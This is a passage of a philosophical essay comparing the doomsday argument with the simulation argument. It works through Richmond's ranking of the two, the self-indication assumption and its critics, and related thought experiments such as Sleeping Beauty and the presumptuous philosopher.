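The doomsday argument also faces a problem of total evidence. In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that we know much more about humanity than our birth rank. If a population of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, you would expect it to keep growing, even though this would make the present bacteria unusually early. Human population growth likewise points to a larger future population, though we also have reasons to think that growth will stop. Schwarz finds it very hard to say what all this evidence supports overall. He agreed with a reader that his main point was that the usual versions of the doomsday argument ignore the total evidence requirement.

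A defender can put the extra evidence into the priors. The argument then depends heavily on Richmond's fourth claim, that the priors and likelihoods are plausible. This is harder to establish than it looks in examples with only two hypotheses. Schwarz instead tries an equal prior for every total population from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. After you learn that your birth rank is about 50 billion, the probability of each remaining total N is proportional to 1/N. A total of 100 billion is then a thousand times as probable as a total of 100 trillion, but there are far more large totals than small ones, so the probability that we are in the first half of all humans is about 0.997.

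Birth rank still has an enormous effect in this calculation, cutting your credence in totals above 10⁹⁹ from 90 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the prior favoured large totals so heavily that even this shift does not make early extinction likely. A doomsday argument that used an equal prior over all totals, the kind Richmond described in 2008, would therefore not have an alarming conclusion.

The lottery depends on still more speculative numbers, because we have no data on how many simulations posthumans would run or how many simulated people would resemble us. In the example above, the second number largely determined whether the lottery had any effect. Richmond's fourth claim is therefore easier to defend for a doomsday argument about biological humans, because we at least have estimates of past population and can study the threats we face.

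Another of Schwarz's examples shows that better priors may not be enough. Suppose we have built a device that will destroy humanity if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee our survival for millions of years if it is odd. With only two possibilities, equal priors seem reasonable. Yet doomsday reasoning makes us almost certain that the digit is even. If this is absurd, the mistake seems to be treating ourselves as random members of the human race.

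### What Bostrom could accept

Even if the doomsday lottery succeeded, Bostrom would not have to give up his three-way disjunction. In his reply to Brueckner, he separates the disjunction from the further inference about what you should believe about yourself. The lottery makes a simulated majority less probable but does not weaken that inference. For example, in the first version of H2, your credence that you are simulated *if H2 is true* remains 0.999 however improbable H2 becomes.

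H1 could come about either because people die out before they can run simulations or because they survive and choose not to. These correspond to Bostrom's first two options. A doomsday shift supports the first option for our own civilisation, and for others to the extent that ours is typical. Bostrom could therefore accept the lottery as a reason to spread his credence less evenly over the three options.

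Weatherson's objection more directly challenges the conditional that Richmond wants to resist, because it would allow someone to expect most observers to be simulated and still believe that they themselves are not.

### Why Richmond accepts neither argument

Richmond considers doomsday arguments "probabilistically, epistemically and metaphysically stronger" than simulation arguments, but he does not recommend replacing a belief in simulations with a belief in doom.

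Richmond told Marshall that he finds a modest version of anthropic reasoning plausible. We need liquid water and oxygen, so we should not be surprised to live on a planet that has them, even though most of the universe is empty space. This reasoning relies on known facts about what observers like us require. The doomsday and simulation arguments extend it to the numbers of people who might exist in the future or inside computers. Richmond does not think that someone who accepts the modest version is "obliged to follow either argument terribly far".

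In the same interview he saw merit in the criticism that doomsday reasoning asks us to "discount selectively data about our location in history". This is partly compatible with his 2008 defence, in which he wrote that the argument "does not incite us to discard any portion" of our evidence, though the two remarks sound opposed. In 2008 he was contrasting the doomsday argument with parodies that dismiss the physical evidence of an ancient Earth.

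But to give your birth rank a likelihood of 1 in 200 billion, you have to imagine that you don't know when you live, and could as easily have been a Roman or someone born in the 25th century. You can legitimately set evidence aside to calculate its likelihood, provided that you take all of it into account in the end. In the standard doomsday argument, you bring back only your birth rank. You also know that you live in a world with nuclear weapons and computers, which is relevant to how long humanity will last. Unless these facts have already gone into the priors, anyone making the doomsday argument is discounting evidence selectively, which is Richmond's own charge against parodies of the argument.

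## Philosophers who rank the two arguments differently

Peter Lewis reverses Richmond's ranking. In *A note on the Simulation Argument* (2011), he called the simulation argument the better of the two. The later version of the paper, *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013), went further and concluded that the simulation argument succeeds and the doomsday argument fails. Lewis grants that the two have a similar structure, since in both you consider where you are among a set of possibilities and reach a surprising conclusion, but he thinks they differ enough for one to work without the other. He cites Richmond's 2008 paper as an earlier discussion of the pair. The abstract of Richmond's 2016 paper names Bostrom as its target and does not mention Lewis.

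Someone who rejects Lewis's own reasons can still reach his ranking simply by adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers.

### How SIA reverses the ranking

In the doomsday example, with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people, SIA and your birth rank shift the odds by a factor of 1,000 in opposite directions, so your credence in the smaller total stays at 0.05. Richmond accepted this arithmetic in 2008 and saw the appeal of the result, which fits the intuition that your birth rank should have no bearing on how long humanity lasts.

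Nothing similar happens with simulations. Take the lottery with equal priors for no simulations and for 999 simulations of the human population. SIA raises the odds for the simulations from even to 1,000 to 1. Your apparent birth rank of 60 billion was equally probable on both hypotheses, so it does not bring the odds back down. Your credence that you are simulated is

1,000/1,001 × 999/1,000 = 999/1,001 ≈ 0.998

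Without SIA it was 0.4995. SIA affects the two cases differently because it in effect weights each hypothesis by the number of people who share your evidence. A longer future adds people, but none with a birth rank of 60 billion, whereas each ancestor-simulation adds one more person who seems to have that rank.

SIA also removes the lottery's problem with reference classes. When 990 of the 999 simulated populations knew they were simulated, your credence that you were simulated was 0.009 if your reference class included them and 0.45 if it did not. With SIA you only need to count the people in your position, of whom there are ten if there are simulations and one if there are not. The odds for simulations are therefore 10 to 1, and your credence that you are simulated is 10/11 × 9/10, or about 0.82, with either class. Richmond claims more robust reference classes as a merit of his arguments,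 but a supporter of SIA does not need to choose a reference class.

Philosophers who take the simulation argument seriously usually arrive at much lower figures. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites Bostrom's estimate of about 20 per cent for our being simulated and David Chalmers's rough figure of 25 per cent. If your prior is 20 per cent for a world with 999 simulated people to each unsimulated one, and 80 per cent for a world with no simulations, SIA raises your credence that you are simulated to about 0.995. Bostrom avoids this result because he rejects SIA.

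Rejecting SIA has consequences for the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put you to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake you once if it falls heads and twice if it falls tails, and a drug makes you forget the first waking. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin fell heads? "Halfers" answer a half, since the coin was fair. "Thirders" answer a third, because they treat the three possible wakings as equally likely, and SIA implies that they are right. If one unsimulated person replaces the single waking, and one unsimulated person and 999 simulated ones replace the two wakings, the thirder's reasoning gives the world without simulations a probability of 1 in 1,001. A thirder who wants to keep that probability at 20 per cent has to explain why the two cases differ.

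SIA would help Thomas as well. A believer in the doomsday argument could answer Thomas by lowering the probability that the world contains simulations, given that you are unsimulated, from 0.1 to about 0.001. Under SIA, that probability stays at 0.1 if both possible worlds contain the same number of unsimulated people, and Thomas's credence of 0.91 in being simulated stands.

Carlsmith defends both SIA and a simulation argument in his thesis. From the simulation argument he concludes only that either the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people of certain types is not high, or we are simulated.

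### The price of SIA

The main objection to SIA is Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher, who uses SIA to settle a question in cosmology without an experiment. In Bostrom's original version, one theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, so the philosopher favours it by a trillion to one. Even if cosmologists ran the experiment and got a result a million times more probable on the theory with fewer observers, the philosopher would still favour the other theory by a million to one.

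Ken Olum, a physicist who supports SIA, accepted this conclusion, as Bostrom notes in his annotated list of papers, *The Doomsday Argument*. According to Monton, Olum also suggested that theories of very large universes might deserve priors that shrink in proportion to their size, which would cancel the effect. Monton objected that the story stipulates equal priors. He proposed instead to cancel the effect with a doomsday argument that does not use birth ranks. Bostrom replies in his list that everybody comes from some planet or region, so if Monton were right, all observers would have a reason to favour the smaller theory, whatever their evidence. Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, found several arguments for SIA flawed or at best inconclusive, and concluded that opponents of the doomsday argument need a different way to resist it.

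SIA leads to equally presumptuous conclusions about simulations. It seems to be a question about technology and motives whether civilisations survive long enough to run simulations and would want to. Yet SIA raises a prior of one in a thousand for the 999 simulations to a credence of about a half before anyone has studied the technology or the motives. Anyone who finds the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning absurd has the same reason to distrust the figure of 0.998.

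A supporter of SIA can soften this by admitting some doubt about the rule. Someone who divides their credence equally between SIA and the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with simulated people in the reference class, has a credence of about 0.75 that they are simulated. In the doomsday example, the same person's credence in the smaller total is about 0.52. These figures start from different priors, so comparing them does not show which argument is stronger, but a person with this much doubt cannot ignore either.

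### Rejecting the doomsday argument without SIA

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that rejecting SIA is worse than accepting it, because every other view leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose there will ever be either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion humans, and you do not yet know when you live. If you reject SIA, your existence gives you no reason to favour the larger total. You then learn that you are among the first 100 billion people. This was certain if the smaller total is correct but had a one in a million chance if the larger is, so the odds for the smaller total rise a millionfold. To cancel this shift, you would have to favour the larger total by a million to one before learning your position, as SIA recommends.

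Adelstein then applies doomsday reasoning to future chance events. In the example, a device will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50, and there are few other threats. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people, doomsday reasoning raises the odds of a 47 from 1:49 to 1,000:49, a probability of about 0.95.

Bostrom had already described a stranger case, in which Adam and Eve resolve to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer passes their cave. By doomsday reasoning, Adam can be confident that a deer will appear. Bostrom accepted this, arguing that Adam's resolution does not cause the deer to appear and that sound reasoning can mislead people in very unusual positions. Adelstein thinks this misses the point, because Adam should not be confident that a deer will appear.

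Under SIA, the probability of a 47 stays at 1 in 50. SIA can still make you confident about the outcomes of past chance events, such as a poker game a century ago that determined how many people would be born. Adelstein finds this much easier to accept, since we often use present evidence to infer that something improbable happened in the past.

Adelstein argues against the alternative of leaving future people out of the reference class. He imagines an Adam who does not know that he is the first human, and who gives equal credence to the first human having no descendants and to a total of ten billion people. A voice then tells Adam that he is the first. If Adam had learned that he came later, he would have been certain of the larger total, so he cannot consistently treat the news that he is first as no evidence.

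This is persuasive about someone who starts out ignorant. Most of us have never been in that position, so a critic might say that we have no earlier credence to revise. Richmond could not easily make this objection, because his defence against the Ussherian parody treats birth rank as something we discovered from evidence.

Bostrom describes a case in which SSA cancels the doomsday shift without SIA. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he supposes you know that the universe contains a million civilisations of 200 billion people and a million of 200 trillion. If all these people are in your reference class, you are a thousand times more likely to be human if humanity is one of the large civilisations. That offsets the improbability of being so early in a large one. This works only because you know the proportion of large civilisations. If you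 don't, doomsday reasoning leads you to conclude that a larger proportion are small than you thought.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, goes further and argues that even giving more weight to universes with larger populations does not defeat the doomsday argument, once we consider how observers might be distributed in space. He puts the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent. It is hard to see how his claim about weighting could be right for SIA as defined here. If every civilisation lasts long enough to have a 60 billionth member, the proportion of small civilisations does not affect how many people have that rank, so SIA gives no reason to revise our estimate of that proportion.

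Adelstein also argues that SIA's rivals are presumptuous about the past. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people like us, a follower of SSA would tell them that their data must be wrong. Suppose six billion people are alive today, and the total number who have ever lived is either 60 billion or 6 quadrillion. Your chance of being alive today is 1 in 10 on the smaller total and 1 in a million on the larger. If you started with even odds and the excavations favoured the larger total by 10,000 to 1, SSA would still leave you favouring the smaller by 10 to 1. Richmond replied to Chambers that we have records of the past, but this example suggests that the reply works only when those records are strong enough to outweigh SSA's shift towards the smaller total.

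SIA also has a doomsday problem, which Adelstein credits to Katja Grace. We see no aliens, so something must prevent most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. This obstacle may come early, for example at the origin of life, or late, after civilisations reach our stage. More people reach our stage if the obstacle comes late, so SIA favours a late obstacle, which would still be ahead of us. One of Adelstein's replies is that civilisations which get past the obstacle might run vast simulations of early life, putting even more people in our apparent position. A supporter of SIA who gives this reply avoids the doomsday conclusion by accepting a higher probability that we are simulated.

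Adelstein also replies that SIA supports an infinite universe, where early and late obstacles would leave equally many people. But an infinite universe also causes trouble for the simulation argument. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that infinities are hard to compare, so infinitely many simulated worlds need not outnumber infinitely many real ones. They suggest counting only the simulations in the observable universe. A supporter of SIA cannot easily adopt this limit, because SIA gives weight to observers wherever they are.

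### Combining the two arguments

Turchin and colleagues accept both arguments. They think we are probably simulated, and that the doomsday argument then implies our simulation will end soon. They think most simulations would stop once they had modelled what their makers wanted to study, such as a global catastrophe or the arrival of superhuman AI. They expect nearly all of the most probable types of simulation to be at risk of ending within hundreds of years or less.

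They also think that our simulators are more likely to be aliens than our descendants. If so, human extinction would not prevent simulations of us, so evidence that humanity will die out early would do less to show that we are unsimulated. However, they add that if our extinction were inevitable, other civilisations would probably be just as fragile.

Aranyosi (2004) combines the doomsday and simulation arguments and concludes that humanity will almost surely reach a posthuman stage and that we are almost surely not simulated. These conclusions rule out two of the three options in Bostrom's disjunction, leaving only the third, that posthuman civilisations run hardly any ancestor-simulations. Someone who accepts both Aranyosi's conclusions and the disjunction therefore needs evidence about posthuman motives, but Bostrom writes on his website *The Simulation Argument* that we currently lack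 grounds for eliminating any of the three options.

Aranyosi and Richmond both resist the conclusions that we are simulated and that doom is near. But in *The doomsday simulation argument*, Aranyosi holds that Bostrom's argument needs only a weaker indifference principle than the doomsday argument does, and this view counts against Richmond's ranking. Someone could accept the weaker principle and reject the stronger one, which would give them a reason to rank the arguments as Lewis does.
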